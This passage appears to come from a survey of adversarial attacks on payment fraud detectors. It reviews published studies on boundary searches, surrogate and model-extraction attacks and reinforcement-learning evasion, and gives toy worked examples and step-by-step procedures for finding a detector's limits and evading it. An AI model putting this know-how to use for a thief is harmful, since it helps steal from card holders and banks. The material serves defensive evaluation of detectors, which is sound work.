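An image attack uses most of its queries to make the altered image look like the original, but a thief only needs the altered payment to be profitable. In the toy example, the first halving search ends at €443 sent at an odd hour. Moving the payment into the customer's usual hours raises the limit to just under €500. A method that minimises distance from the payment the thief originally wanted may keep the odd hour, although the thief gains nothing from it. Minimising lost profit instead makes more sense, and Lowd and Meek's cost function allows this. The thief can also stop as soon as the payment is profitable enough. For both reasons, query counts from image research may be too high for fraud.

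Categories such as country also make the search harder, because an attacker can't change them slightly the way they can change a payment amount by a cent. Models usually store a category as a row of yes-or-no columns with exactly one "yes", a format called one-hot encoding. Random noise turns this into something like 0.7 France and 0.3 Belgium, which no payment form accepts. Rounding it back to France removes the change, and if the same happens to the other features, the attacker's next probe repeats a payment they already tried.

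The values in an input must also be consistent with one another. For example, the monthly instalment on a loan follows from the amount, the interest rate and the term. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes a monitoring system that quarantines inconsistent inputs and returns a rejection. An attacker who mistakes that rejection for the model's decision will misjudge where the model's decision boundary lies.

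Decision trees make gradients hard to estimate. If a tree splits the amount at €300 and €500, payments of €399 and €401 get the same score and the finite difference is zero. The attacker has to make larger changes or search at random. HopSkipJump doesn't need the slope of the score, but its convergence proof assumes a smooth scoring function and so doesn't cover trees. The method may still work on them in practice.

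### Cartella and colleagues' test on imbalanced data

Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues at Sony made an early attempt to adapt these methods to fraud in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021). They started from the versions of ZOO, Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public software library. Their main dataset was German Credit, which holds 1,000 loan applications with 20 features each. They treated the 300 rejected applications as frauds and trained a gradient-boosted tree model with XGBoost. The model caught 82 of the rejected applications in the test data, or 91%, though more than half of the applications it flagged were good ones. The researchers then used the attacks to try to get those 82 accepted.

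The unmodified attacks got none of them through, because the library assumed a threshold of 0.5. Fraud models see few frauds in training and so tend to give low scores, and Cartella and colleagues had set their threshold at 0.192. An attack that brought the score down to 0.45 would stop there and count as a success in the software, while the detector would still block the application. For ZOO, they replaced the quantity to be minimised with

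max(s − τ, −ν)

where s is the score and τ the threshold. With ν set to 0, this reaches its minimum exactly when the detector accepts the application.

| | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with the library's threshold | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Success with the correct threshold | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unrealistic values at that stage | 47.6% | 87.0% | 1.6% |
| Success with realistic values and only editable fields changed | 100% | 100% | 100% |

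The jump from 0% to 100% mostly reflects an error in the set-up, because an attacker who sees a real detector's decisions would never mistake a refusal for an acceptance. The last row is more informative. The attacks still succeeded every time after Cartella and colleagues made them use whole numbers where required, keep categories valid and leave some fields unchanged.

The result in that row depends on which fields count as editable. The attack could not change credit history, personal status and sex, other debtors or guarantors, or age. In one case it changed only the status of the applicant's checking account, and the score fell from 0.275 to 0.127. A lender might well be able to verify that status. Someone paying with a stolen card has much less freedom to change the inputs than this loan applicant, which may help explain why Lunghi found that common attacks work poorly in card fraud.

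Cartella and colleagues also wanted the altered applications to get past human investigators. They wrote a distance measure that penalises changes to fields an investigator would probably check, which reduced the number of such changes in the Boundary Attack from 592 to 214. This would help an attacker against a lender that reviews accepted applications.

The attacker in this study has the detector's training set. Cartella and colleagues justify this by arguing that each layer of a system should be secure even if another layer fails. But their results therefore can't show that an attacker could succeed without the data. They report a 100% success rate but not how many queries the attacks used.

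The researchers ran one test on a live fraud detector, which they don't identify. They used a surrogate model to prepare 44 altered frauds, then submitted them to the detector. It gave 35 of them a lower score than the original fraud and automatically accepted six, or 13.6%. With so few attempts, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 27%. About one acceptance for every seven submissions may be often enough for a criminal, but only for one who already has a good surrogate.

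### Keeping the search within valid records

Later attacks build the rules of the data into the search. Simonetto and colleagues test models with the Constrained Adaptive Attack, which combines two methods, CAPGD and MOEVA. CAPGD uses the model's gradient to alter a record and corrects changes that break the rules, so it needs access to the model's internals. MOEVA is a genetic algorithm that repeatedly recombines and changes the best records in a population of altered ones, favouring those that fool the model, differ little from the original and break few rules. A search like this can work from the model's outputs.

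One of the datasets in *TabularBench* has 1.22 million loan requests, with 28 features and nine rules that connect them. The attack had very different effects on five neural networks with similar accuracy:

| Neural network | Accuracy on ordinary loan requests | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% |
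| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% |

STG was by far the most robust of these models, but a bank choosing among them by ordinary accuracy would have ranked it last. The figures are for standard training, and adversarial training raises TabTransformer's accuracy under attack to 70.3%. The attacker also had white-box access, so the figures are closer to a worst case than to what someone could do by probing. The benchmark covers only neural networks, although Simonetto and colleagues describe XGBoost as the best non-neural model for these tasks and about as accurate as the neural ones.

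For models with standard training, they found no relation between robustness to attacks that ignore the rules and robustness to attacks that follow them. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) found a large difference between the two kinds of attack on a neural network trained on data from the US lender Lending Club, with a test set of about 26,800 loans. When they let CAPGD change the records freely and then discarded the invalid ones, an average of 3.7 successful evasions remained. When they corrected each record during the attack and allowed changes only to fields the borrower controls, the average was 2,832.3.

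The gap arises because changing fields freely almost never satisfies an exact equation such as the instalment formula. If the attack recalculates the instalment each time it raises the loan amount, the record stays valid and the search can continue. Someone who tested the model only with free changes would conclude that it was almost impossible to evade.

The result was different for IEEE-CIS, a dataset of 590,540 online transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Keeping the records valid during the attack again produced more successful evasions, but restricting changes to the fields an attacker controls then suppressed them. This difference from the German Credit test fits the fact that a loan applicant fills in much of the record the model sees, while a thief making a payment controls a small part of it. For payments, limiting the features an attacker can control may protect the detector more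 than keeping its parameters secret.

The black-box results in *FraudBench* are less complete. CAPGD cannot attack XGBoost, which has no gradient, so Zeng and colleagues mainly used Square Attack, a random search guided by the model's scores. They ran HopSkipJump on only part of the benchmark because it took too much computation. They applied the data rules only after each search, by discarding invalid records, the same method that made the Lending Club model look so safe. Even so, counting only valid evasions instead of all evasions changed which type of model appeared most robust.

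### A decision-only attack designed for tables

*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that uses only the model's decisions and works on data with both numbers and categories. The attack changes the most influential features until the decision flips, then uses binary search to find the boundary. It then moves features back towards their original values one at a time, as long as the decision stays flipped. Each change must respect the feature's valid range and type.

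On a dataset of credit card applications, the attack succeeded in 95.8% of cases against XGBoost, 95.9% against a random forest (an average over many decision trees) and 96.8% against TabPFN, a neural network pretrained for tables. An earlier black-box attack on the same dataset, which Kazoom and colleagues list for comparison, succeeded in 32.4% to 86.1% of cases, depending on the model. The models were deciding whether to approve applications, not detecting fraud, but the result shows that their lack of gradients gives tree models little protection.

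Kazoom and colleagues say that the attack needs few queries, but they report the number of iterations rather than queries. The maximum was 10 iterations, and the attack used all 10 on average against the three models above. By their analysis, the last stage can take up to K × d queries, where d is the number of features and K is the number of changes tried on each. With 30 features and 10 changes each, that is up to 300 queries, in addition to those needed to find the boundary.

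The attack also needs more than decisions, because it ranks the features by their SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Calculating these usually requires running the model many times and seeing its scores, or having access to its internals, and the reported iterations don't include that work. The success rates are for the version that aims at a chosen answer by steering each record towards the average of examples with that answer. Kazoom and colleagues suggest taking those examples from the training data.

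## Copying the detector with a surrogate model

The searches described so far send every trial to the live detector, including the many that fail. An attacker with a surrogate copy of the detector can run most trials privately, using some computing time, and submit only the payments that the surrogate accepts. Building a surrogate takes records, probes or both, and published attacks vary greatly in how much of each they use.

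The copy doesn't have to be exact. Suppose an attacker has this slightly wrong version of the toy detector:

copy's score = amount / €110 + 3.2 if the payee is new + 0.5 for each earlier payment attempt in the last hour

With a threshold of 8, the copy's limit for a first payment to a new payee is (8 − 3.2) × €110 = €528. The real limit is €500, so the real detector refuses a payment at the copy's limit. A thief can allow for this error by submitting only payments that the copy scores at 7 or less. The largest of these is €418, which the real detector scores at 7.18 and accepts. That is about €80 less per payment than the real limit allows.

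This works because inputs that fool one model tend to fool another trained for the same task, a property called transferability. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) attributes it to the similar decision boundaries of the two models. That similarity varies a lot, and the live detector accepted few of the frauds that Cartella and colleagues had prepared on a surrogate.

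### Solving for the formula from scores

If a detector returns its score, an attacker can sometimes calculate the formula exactly. The toy detector's score is a weighted sum of three inputs plus a constant, which happens to be zero, so four scores are enough to find the three weights and the constant.

| Payment | Score | What the attacker can work out |
|---|---|---|
| €100, known payee, no earlier attempts | 1 | Starting point |
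| €200, known payee, no earlier attempts | 2 | Each €100 adds 1 point, so the constant is 0 |
| €100, new payee, no earlier attempts | 4 | A new payee adds 3 points |
| €100, known payee, one earlier attempt | 1.5 | An earlier attempt adds 0.5 points |

These readings don't reveal the threshold, so the attacker still has to find where refusals begin, for example with the 10-probe halving search. That search alone gives the limit for one kind of payment, but an attacker who also has the formula can calculate the limit for every other kind.

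Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, did this with logistic regression, a model that squeezes such a sum into a number between 0 and 1:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

Here x is the list of d features, w holds their weights and β is the constant. Undoing the squeeze turns each reading into a linear equation:

w·x + β = ln[f(x) / (1 − f(x))]

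The equations have d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 independent readings solve them. Tramèr and colleagues copied models trained on a range of public datasets with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and each copy agreed with its original on every input they tested.

The number of scores an attacker needs doesn't depend on the size of the training set. If a bank fitted a logistic regression with 27 features to 100 million payments, 28 scores would be enough to copy it. The attacker only has to recover the 28 parameters that the bank has already worked out, without learning what fraud looks like. This result is the strongest evidence for the claim about training data, but it requires a very simple model, precise scores, and features that the attacker can set independently.

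A neural network has more unknowns and no exact solution. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a small one with 2,225 parameters. One query per parameter gave a copy that agreed with the network on 98.7% of test records. Five per parameter raised this to 99.96% and took 11,125 queries, about a third of the number of training records.

Decision trees need another method because their scores jump between fixed values. Tramèr and colleagues used the score to identify which leaf, or end point of the tree, a record had reached. They varied one feature at a time until the score changed, which showed where the tree splits, then explored the new leaf the same way.

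| Tree trained on | Records in the dataset | Leaves | Queries | Agreement on test records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 26 | 1,722 | 100% |
| Email spam | 4,601 | 219 | 42,324 | 87.2% |
| US tax patterns | 191,283 | 318 | 101,057 | 100% |

For the two smaller datasets, copying the tree took more queries than it had training records. Allowing incomplete records reduced the query counts to 1,150, 21,808 and 29,609, but no payment form accepts a payment without an amount. The copied models were also single trees, whereas some of the ECB workshop banks use gradient boosting, which combines many trees, so a score no longer identifies one leaf.

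These counts are ten years old, and newer results on how well such attacks scale are mixed. *TrEEStealer* (2026), a study of attacks that exploit hardware leaks, retested the 2016 tree method. The method copied one tree perfectly but generated so many queries on another that it ran out of time. In *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025), by contrast, the number of queries needed to copy a random forest exactly grew with the number of nodes to the power of 0.38. At that rate, a forest with ten times as many nodes would take about 2.4 times as many queries.

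That attack depends on unusually informative feedback. Each answer comes with a counterfactual explanation, a changed version of the input that would have led to the other decision. For example, a bank might refuse a €600 payment and add that €499 would have gone through.

### Training a copy on decisions

An attacker who sees only a service's decisions can use them as labels to train a copy. Tramèr and colleagues compared several ways to choose the queries. Lowd and Meek's boundary search took about 2,050 queries on average to copy a logistic regression, 50 times as many as solving equations. Adaptive retraining took fewer queries than the boundary search. In this method, the attacker queries some random inputs, trains a copy on the answers, queries the inputs that the copy classifies with the least confidence, and repeats. With 827 queries on average, the copy matched the original on over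 99% of tested inputs.

Adaptive retraining worked about as well when the attacker could submit only raw values and the service turned categories into yes-or-no columns. This is closer to real payments, where the bank computes the features. But anyone can work out the columns for "France" or "Belgium" from the raw input, unlike aggregated features.

Papernot and colleagues trained copies of neural networks and created most of the training inputs artificially. They uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits to MetaMind, an online service, which trained a network on them without revealing its design. They then attacked the network as follows:

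1. Collect a small seed set of about 100 images.
2. Ask the target network to label them.
3. Train a surrogate on the labelled images.
4. Make a new image from each existing one by shifting every pixel slightly, up or down depending on how it affects the surrogate's output. This doubles the set.
5. Have the target label the new images, retrain the surrogate, and continue for six rounds.

Training the surrogate from 100 starting images takes 100 × 2⁶ = 6,400 queries. The researchers then altered 10,000 test images to fool the surrogate and sent them to the target.

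| Seed set | Digits the surrogate read correctly | Altered images that fooled the target |
|---|---|---|
| 150 images from the standard test collection | 81.2% | 84.2% |
| 100 digits the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad | 67.0% | 78.7% |

The second surrogate misclassified a third of ordinary digits but was still nearly as useful for the attack. On traffic signs, altered images from a surrogate with 60% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from surrogates with 71%. Papernot and colleagues concluded that a surrogate's accuracy is not strongly correlated with how well its altered images transfer. Surrogates trained with 800 queries produced altered images that a model hosted by Amazon misclassified 96.2% of the time and one hosted by Google 88.9% of the time.

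This method is harder to apply to fraud. A hundred digits contain about ten examples of each class, but at the Irish rate a hundred random payments would almost certainly contain no fraud, so the attacker would have to produce the blocked examples by probing. The seeds mattered even though there were so few of them, because the surrogates failed to learn when Papernot and colleagues queried random noise instead. Decision trees were the hardest of the five kinds of model to copy. Surrogate networks using the basic method agreed with a tree on 63% of test images, compared with 78% to 82% for the other four.

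### Copying without real records

Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, copied image classifiers without seed images, using only artificial inputs and the probabilities that the target returned. Their copy of a classifier for photographs of house numbers reached 99% of the original's accuracy after 2 million queries. Their copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 92% after 20 million, the equivalent of 400 queries for each of the 50,000 training images that the attacker avoided collecting.

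A payment has dozens of values rather than thousands, so copying a fraud detector without data may take far fewer queries. Knowing roughly what genuine records look like also helps. In *First to Possess His Statistics* (2021), the attacker generates records from published statistics about the training data, such as the mean, variance, minimum and maximum. The copies performed about as well as those from an earlier attack that starts with samples of the target's training data. A bank might publish its customers' average payment, but is much less likely to publish how often they pay a new IBAN within an hour of another payment.

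Artificial records can also miss important combinations of features. If a detector blocks large payments only when the payee is new, an attacker who never tries a large payment to a new payee won't discover the rule. *TabKD* (Pereira, Khadka and Lei, 2026) addresses this by dividing each feature into ranges at the points where the target's answers change. It then trains a generator to produce records in which every pair of ranges from two different features appears about equally often. The generator also favours records on which the target and the copy disagree.

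One of the datasets covers 30,000 credit card customers and has 23 features, which form 253 pairs. Splitting each feature into five ranges would give 25 combinations per pair, or 6,325 in total, but each record covers 253 of them at once. In 14 of 16 tests, across four datasets and four types of model, including XGBoost and random forests, the copies agreed with the target more often than those from five earlier methods. The method requires the target's probabilities, so an attacker who sees only "accepted" or "declined" couldn't use it without modifying it.

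These attacks can be set beside the two main surrogate experiments on fraud data, FICO's copy of Falcon and the test by Carminati and colleagues:

| Attack | Real records the attacker starts with | Queries to build the copy | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues, logistic regression | None | 41 on average | Scores |
| Tramèr and colleagues, logistic regression | None | 827 on average | Decisions |
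| Papernot and colleagues, handwritten digits | 100 | 6,400 | Decisions |
| Truong and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | None | 20 million | Scores |
| Zoldi and Liu, card fraud | 1 million | 1 million | Scores |
| Carminati and colleagues, bank fraud | 548,833, plus a month of each victim's payments | None | None |

The small numbers come from simple models and digits. Both experiments on fraud data used a great many real transactions.

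### A surrogate built from bank data and no probes

In their 2020 study, Carminati and colleagues gave the black-box attacker plenty of data and no chance to probe. The attacker held 548,833 transactions from 2012 and 2013. The bank's detectors had learned from transactions between October 2014 and January 2015, and the attacks took place in February 2015. The attacker proceeded as follows:

1. Train a random forest on the old transactions, using a guess at the bank's features.
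2. Choose an amount to steal.
3. List possible times for the payment. For each past payment by the victim, these are the moment just after it and the moments just after an hour, a day, a week and a month have passed. The victim's counts and totals change at these times, so there is no need to try every minute.
4. Add each candidate payment to the victim's history, compute the aggregated features, and run the surrogate on the result.
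5. Submit only the payments that the surrogate accepts.

Because the attacker starts from a raw payment and computes the aggregates afterwards, the impossible combinations that trouble image-style attacks never arise.

Carminati and colleagues tried three strategies, each with 1,600 planned frauds: 20 payments of €2,500 from each of 80 victims, 10 of €10,000 from each of 160, and five of €15,000 from each of 320. They attacked six detectors: four standard models, an active learning system that retrains a random forest on analysts' verdicts, and Banksealer, a system the partner bank was using. The bank's staff could inspect about 1% of payments, so each detector flagged the 1% with the highest scores.

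The table gives the evasion rates for the €2,500 payments. For comparison, the first column of figures shows how many synthetic frauds each detector missed in validation without an attack.

| Detector | Missed without an attack | Black-box | Black-box with the bank's training data | Grey-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.8% | 63% | 57% | 65% |
| Neural network | 13.3% | 85% | 89% | 88% |
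| XGBoost | 6.4% | 80% | 76% | 84% |
| Logistic regression | 53.8% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Active learning | 10.3% | 54% | 45% | 64% |
| Banksealer | 88.5% | 95% | 94% | not tested |

The black-box evasion rates run from 54% to 100%, although the study's abstract gives 60% as the lower end. They are most impressive for the random forest and XGBoost, which caught nearly all ordinary frauds. Banksealer missed so many ordinary frauds that the 95% evasion rate against it shows little about the attack. The comparison with ordinary frauds is rough, since their amounts and timings differed from the attack's. The researchers also didn't test a thief who sends the same sums at random times, so it is hard to tell how much the surrogate contributed.

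The amounts stolen look less alarming than the evasion rates. The surrogate approved 58.5% of the planned €2,500 payments, worth about €2.34 million. If the random forest had accepted 63% of that, the thief would have made about €1.47 million, but the reported figure is €650,507, or 28%. The active learning system lost only 15%, while logistic regression and Banksealer lost over 90%. The evasion rates and the amounts stolen probably differ partly because Carminati and colleagues average the evasion rate over victims, so a victim with two submitted payments counts as much as one with 20.

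Fewer, larger payments worked better against most detectors. With €15,000 payments, the thief got 34% of the planned total past the random forest, compared with 16% for €2,500 payments. The risk of discovery also fell. The random forest caught at least one fraudulent payment for 93% of victims when the payments were small and for 68% when they were large. For the active learning system, the figure dropped from 100% to 36%.

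Having the bank's training data made almost no difference: the attacker did slightly worse against five of the six detectors and slightly better against the neural network. Knowing how the bank computes its features raised the attacker's success rate by 10 percentage points against the active learning detector and by four or less against the others. Only the white-box attacker, which used the detector itself as its surrogate, got 100% of its submitted payments past every detector, because it submitted only those that would pass. Against the random forest, this attacker submitted 39% of the planned €2,500 payments but still stole €1.58 million, more than twice as much as the black-box attacker.

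The attacker therefore didn't need the right dataset, but still used a large one, with 548,833 transactions. Carminati and colleagues did not vary its size, so their results don't show whether 5,000 would have worked as well. They say a bank dataset is very difficult to obtain.

The old dataset also came from the same bank as the new one, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. The synthetic frauds in both datasets followed the same schemes, so the surrogate and the detectors were trained on closely related examples. An attacker with another bank's records and no labelled examples of the frauds committed against this bank would probably do worse.

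### How well frauds transfer between models

In an appendix, Carminati and colleagues tested standard attacks from image research, assuming an insider who could feed aggregated features straight into the bank's system. They altered frauds until a neural network accepted them, then tried them on a random forest. Two of the attacks got past the network about 98% to 99% of the time, but only 16.1% of the altered frauds got past the random forest, even though both models were trained on the same dataset with the same features.

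Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, report a transfer rate of 94%. They used a public dataset of 284,807 European card transactions from two days in 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. They trained a logistic regression on 80% of the data and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every feature by the same amount ε in the direction that makes the model's error larger:

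x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here J measures the model's error on the input. With ε = 2.2, the share of frauds that the model caught fell from 92% to 56%. Fok and colleagues then took 36 altered frauds that had evaded this model and ran them through a random forest trained on the same data, which missed 34 of them.

The 94% excludes attacks that failed at the first stage. The test data held about 98 frauds, of which the logistic regression originally caught about 90. The 34 that passed both models are about 38% of those 90, which is a fairer comparison with the 16.1%. Raising ε further had no effect, which is strange for a linear model, because a large enough shift should get any fraud through. The computed gradient may have rounded to zero for frauds with scores extremely close to 1, and the attack would then have left them unchanged.

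A thief couldn't make these changes. To protect cardholders, the dataset replaces all features except time and amount with 28 mathematical mixtures of the originals. In one successful example, the attack lowered the amount from €19.73 to €17.53 and shifted all 28 mixtures by 2.2, one of them from −0.15 to −2.35. A thief can lower the amount but can't enter values for the mixtures on a payment form. The experiment also doesn't test an attacker with little data, because both models learned from the same large dataset.

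A study in the INFORMS Journal on Computing, *Black-Box Attack-Based Security Evaluation Framework for Credit Card Fraud Detection Models*, trains the surrogate by semi-supervised learning, which combines a limited number of labelled records with unlabelled ones. This reduces the number of labels the attacker needs, though not necessarily the number of records. The method would suit a thief who has obtained a file of ordinary payments but knows the bank's verdict on only some of them.

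On two real datasets, all six supervised detectors in that study largely lost their ability to identify fraud. Two unsupervised detectors, which look for unusual payments without learning from fraud labels, were less affected, probably because they have no boundary between labelled frauds and genuine payments for the surrogate to imitate. Profiles of normal behaviour still aren't a safe replacement for labels. Banksealer, which relies on such profiles, missed 88.5% of the frauds in Carminati and colleagues' validation data even without an attack.

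## Learning to evade from live attempts alone

An attacker who lacks the records or earlier probes needed to build a surrogate has to practise on the live detector. *FRAUD-RLA*, a 2025 preprint by Lunghi and colleagues, is probably the most direct published test of whether this can work. RLA stands for "reinforcement learning attack". In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a reward for each, and gradually favours those that earn higher rewards. Here the program starts with no transactions, and its only feedback is whether the detector accepted each payment.

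### Using a card to learn or to earn

Every probe of a fraud detector is also a real payment, so each time the attacker has to choose between trying something new (exploration) and repeating what has worked (exploitation).

Suppose a thief has several stolen accounts, each good for one payment to a new payee. The thief already knows that the toy detector accepts €256 and refuses €512, and considers every limit between the two equally likely. A payment of €384 then has an even chance of passing. With n accounts left, sending €256 from each of them earns 256n. Trying €384 once and then repeating the larger amount that works earns, on average,

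½ × 384n + ½ × 256(n − 1) = 320n − 128

Trying €384 raises the thief's average earnings only if he has enough payments left to use the result. With one account left, trying it earns €192 on average instead of €256. With two accounts, the average is €512 whether or not he tries it. With ten, trying it raises the average from €2,560 to €3,072.

The halving search and HopSkipJump don't include this calculation. Lunghi and colleagues add that boundary attacks work locally, so each new fraud takes about as many queries as the last. They wanted an attack that could reuse what it learned on one card on the next.

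### How the program learns

With x_c, x_k and x_u again standing for the controllable, known and unknown features of a payment, each round of FRAUD-RLA runs as follows:

1. The program receives x_k for a new payment.
2. A small neural network with weights θ turns x_k into a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which together define a bell-shaped distribution over the controllable features.
3. The program draws the controllable features from it: x_c ~ N(μ, Σ).
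4. The detector evaluates the whole payment and returns f(x_c, x_k, x_u), which is 1 for a block and 0 for an acceptance.
5. The program receives the reward r = 1 − f(x_c, x_k, x_u), so an accepted payment earns 1 and a blocked one earns 0.
6. It adjusts θ to make accepted values more likely next time and refused values less likely.

In the toy detector, x_c could be the amount and x_k the new-payee flag. The program might begin by drawing amounts around €600 for all payees. Most of these fail for new payees, so the centre of the distribution for new payees moves down, although the program never calculates that their limit is €500. For known payees, anything below €800 passes, so the centre can stay where it is. The wider the distribution, the more the program tries varied amounts instead of repeating what has worked.

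The covariance matrix describes which values go together. For example, a large payment may be normal in a luxury shop but suspicious in a grocery store, and an attacker without data has to discover such links by trial and error. For C controllable features, the network outputs C means and C² numbers for the covariances, or 30 in total for five features.

The attack adjusts θ with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far one update can move the distribution. A second network predicts the reward from the known features, and PPO compares each result with that prediction. Both networks are small, with two hidden layers of 32 units. Lunghi and colleagues used the same settings in every test, reasoning that a real attacker may have no chance to tune the program beforehand.

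### Results against a random forest and a neural network

The tests used three sources of data. The first was a simulator that generated payments between customers and terminals, with features whose meaning is known. The second was the European card data that Fok and colleagues attacked, in which most features are mathematical mixtures of the original ones. The third was a set of artificial classification problems made of clusters of points.

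For each source, Lunghi and colleagues trained a random forest and a neural network and paired each with a rule that refused any payment with a feature among the 10% most extreme values in the training data. The rule kept the program from succeeding with absurd values, but it is much stricter than a bank's rules could be. If it applied to ten unrelated features, it would refuse 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of genuine payments.

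On the simulated payments, the forest caught 82% of ordinary frauds and the network 81%. When the program could set every feature, its success rate against the forest was 15% over the first 300 attempts, 37% over the first 1,000 and 75% over all 4,000. These averages include the early failures, so the later attempts did better than 75%:

| Attempts against the forest | Accepted in this stage | Refused so far |
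|---|---|---|
| 1 to 300 | 15% | 255 |
| 301 to 1,000 | 46% | 630 |
| 1,001 to 4,000 | 88% | 1,000 |

At first the program did slightly worse than the ordinary frauds in the data, 18% of which the forest missed, so an attacker who ran out of cards after 300 attempts would have gained nothing from the method. The neural network was much easier to evade, with success rates of 72%, 86% and 89% over the same numbers of attempts. It refused 84 of the first 300 attempts.

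In these runs the program set the aggregated features directly, including those computed from the customer's and the terminal's history. That contradicts the preprint's own threat model. The runs that leave the aggregates out of the attacker's control are more realistic:

| Detector | Aggregates the attacker neither sees nor controls | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
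| Random forest | None | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Random forest | Customer | 32% | 57% | 74% | 66% |
| Random forest | Terminal | 12% | 28% | 53% | 57% |
| Random forest | Both | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Neural network | None | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Neural network | Customer | 79% | 90% | 92% | 75% |
| Neural network | Terminal | 64% | 85% | 91% | 60% |
| Neural network | Both | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |

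Without access to either kind of aggregate, the program learned almost nothing about the forest. Its success rate rose only from 24% to 28%, and the detector refused about 2,880 of the 4,000 payments. The forest's decision probably depended mostly on the customer and terminal histories, so a payment passed if those looked legitimate, whatever the attacker chose. Terminal aggregates protected the forest more than customer aggregates did, and malware that reads a victim's past payments would not help an attacker work out the terminal aggregates.

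In the same setting, the neural network trained on the same payments stopped only about 60 of the first 300 attempts and about 10 of the next 700. The program did better here than when it could set every value, perhaps because it had fewer values to get right. Against this detector, a few hundred live attempts can entirely replace a training set.

The artificial problems produced an even larger gap between the two detectors. On the easiest one, both classified essentially all ordinary examples correctly, so a bank that tested them only on past fraud would have had no reason to prefer either. But with a quarter of the features fixed and half unknown, the program's success rate over 4,000 attempts was 3% against the forest and 96% against the network.

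On the European card data, the same division of features gave 64% against the forest and 96% against the network. These figures are weaker evidence about real payments, because Lunghi and colleagues chose at random which mixtures the attacker could set. Zeng and colleagues use the same dataset only as a control, because its features are disguised and so allow no meaningful rules for telling a valid payment from an invalid one.

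Using a quite different attack, Carminati and colleagues also found their random forest harder to evade than their neural network. Neither result establishes how hard banks' detectors would be to evade. *FRAUD-RLA* tests no gradient-boosted models, which some of the ECB workshop banks use.

### Mimicry with a thousand genuine records

Lunghi and colleagues knew of no other attack that could start without data under their conditions, so they compared FRAUD-RLA with mimicry, which needs some genuine payments to build its statistical model. Mimicry doesn't use the detector's outputs, so its success rate stays the same across attempts.

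The data are easier to obtain than a labelled training set. At the Irish fraud rate, a random file of 1,000 payments contains 0.1 frauds on average, so an attacker can treat the whole file as genuine without any labels. The researchers compared models fitted to 1,000 genuine records with models fitted to all the genuine records in the training set. These are the success rates against the forest when the attacker controls every feature:

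| Statistical model of genuine payments | 1,000 records | Whole training set |
|---|---|---|
| Every value in the range equally likely | 68% | 69% |
| A separate bell curve for each feature | 67% | 66% |
| One joint bell curve, with correlations | 84% | 83% |
| Mixture of ten joint bell curves | 85% | 86% |

More data made almost no difference, which isn't surprising for models this simple. A joint bell curve over ten features has only 65 parameters, and 1,000 records are plenty to estimate them. Modelling the correlations between features helped far more, adding about 17 percentage points. A more elaborate model might make better use of a large dataset, but the result shows that rough knowledge of genuine payments is useful and can be gained from relatively few records.

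Over 4,000 attempts against the forest, the mixture model, which uses those 1,000 records, would lead to about 600 refusals, compared with 1,000 for FRAUD-RLA. The difference is proportionally much greater over the first 300 attempts, at 45 refusals against 255. An attacker with few cards would therefore do much better to find a small file of genuine payments than to learn by trial.

The file would have to contain the aggregated features as the bank computes them, and the attacker would have to be able to reproduce them. When the attacker controlled neither kind of aggregate, mimicry succeeded only 23% to 26% of the time against the forest, regardless of the statistical model or the number of records. Against the neural network, mimicry succeeded 31% to 33% of the time, while FRAUD-RLA reached 97%. Typical genuine payments usually failed against the network, so the payments FRAUD-RLA settled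 on must have differed from them and exploited a weakness that no file of genuine payments would have revealed.

### What the simulation simplifies

The reward in FRAUD-RLA is 1 for any accepted payment, whatever the amount. Against the toy detector, a program trained on this reward would earn as much for a €4 payment as for a €499 one. The 97% success rate against the neural network may therefore include payments too small to cover the price of a card. A reward equal to the amount stolen would test the claim better, but would probably lower the success rate, because larger payments tend to look more suspicious.

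Each round of the simulation also starts with a new payment whose history doesn't depend on the program's earlier attempts. But a real terminal that received hundreds of failed payments would soon look suspicious. An attacker could spread the attempts over many cards and shops, but would then need access to as many of them as the simulation assumes.

The balanced data probably made evasion harder than it would be against a bank's detector. Lunghi and colleagues made half of the records fraudulent because the class balance doesn't directly affect their attack, but it does affect the detector. On the simulated payments, the forest had a recall of 82% and a precision of 95%, so it blocked about 4% of genuine payments. At the Irish fraud rate, it would raise roughly 430 false alarms for every fraud. A bank that could review only 1% of payments would have to raise the threshold, and more frauds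 would pass.

Other simplifications favour the attacker. The detector answers every attempt immediately, so no payment waits in a queue and no investigator blocks a card the next day. Every feature the attacker controls is numeric, and there is no limit on how often the program can try. Lunghi and colleagues say that a real attack would have to handle categorical features, delayed answers and limits on frequency, and that FRAUD-RLA is no immediate threat to any real system. In his doctoral thesis, Lunghi (2025) presents it as a tool for assessing detectors.

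The detector also stays the same for all 4,000 attempts, which is more realistic if the attacker works quickly. At one attempt a minute, the attempts take just under three days, and a bank that retrains monthly might well not change its model in that time. At 20 attempts a day, they take more than six months, during which the same bank would retrain several times.

### A fraudster who pays for each card

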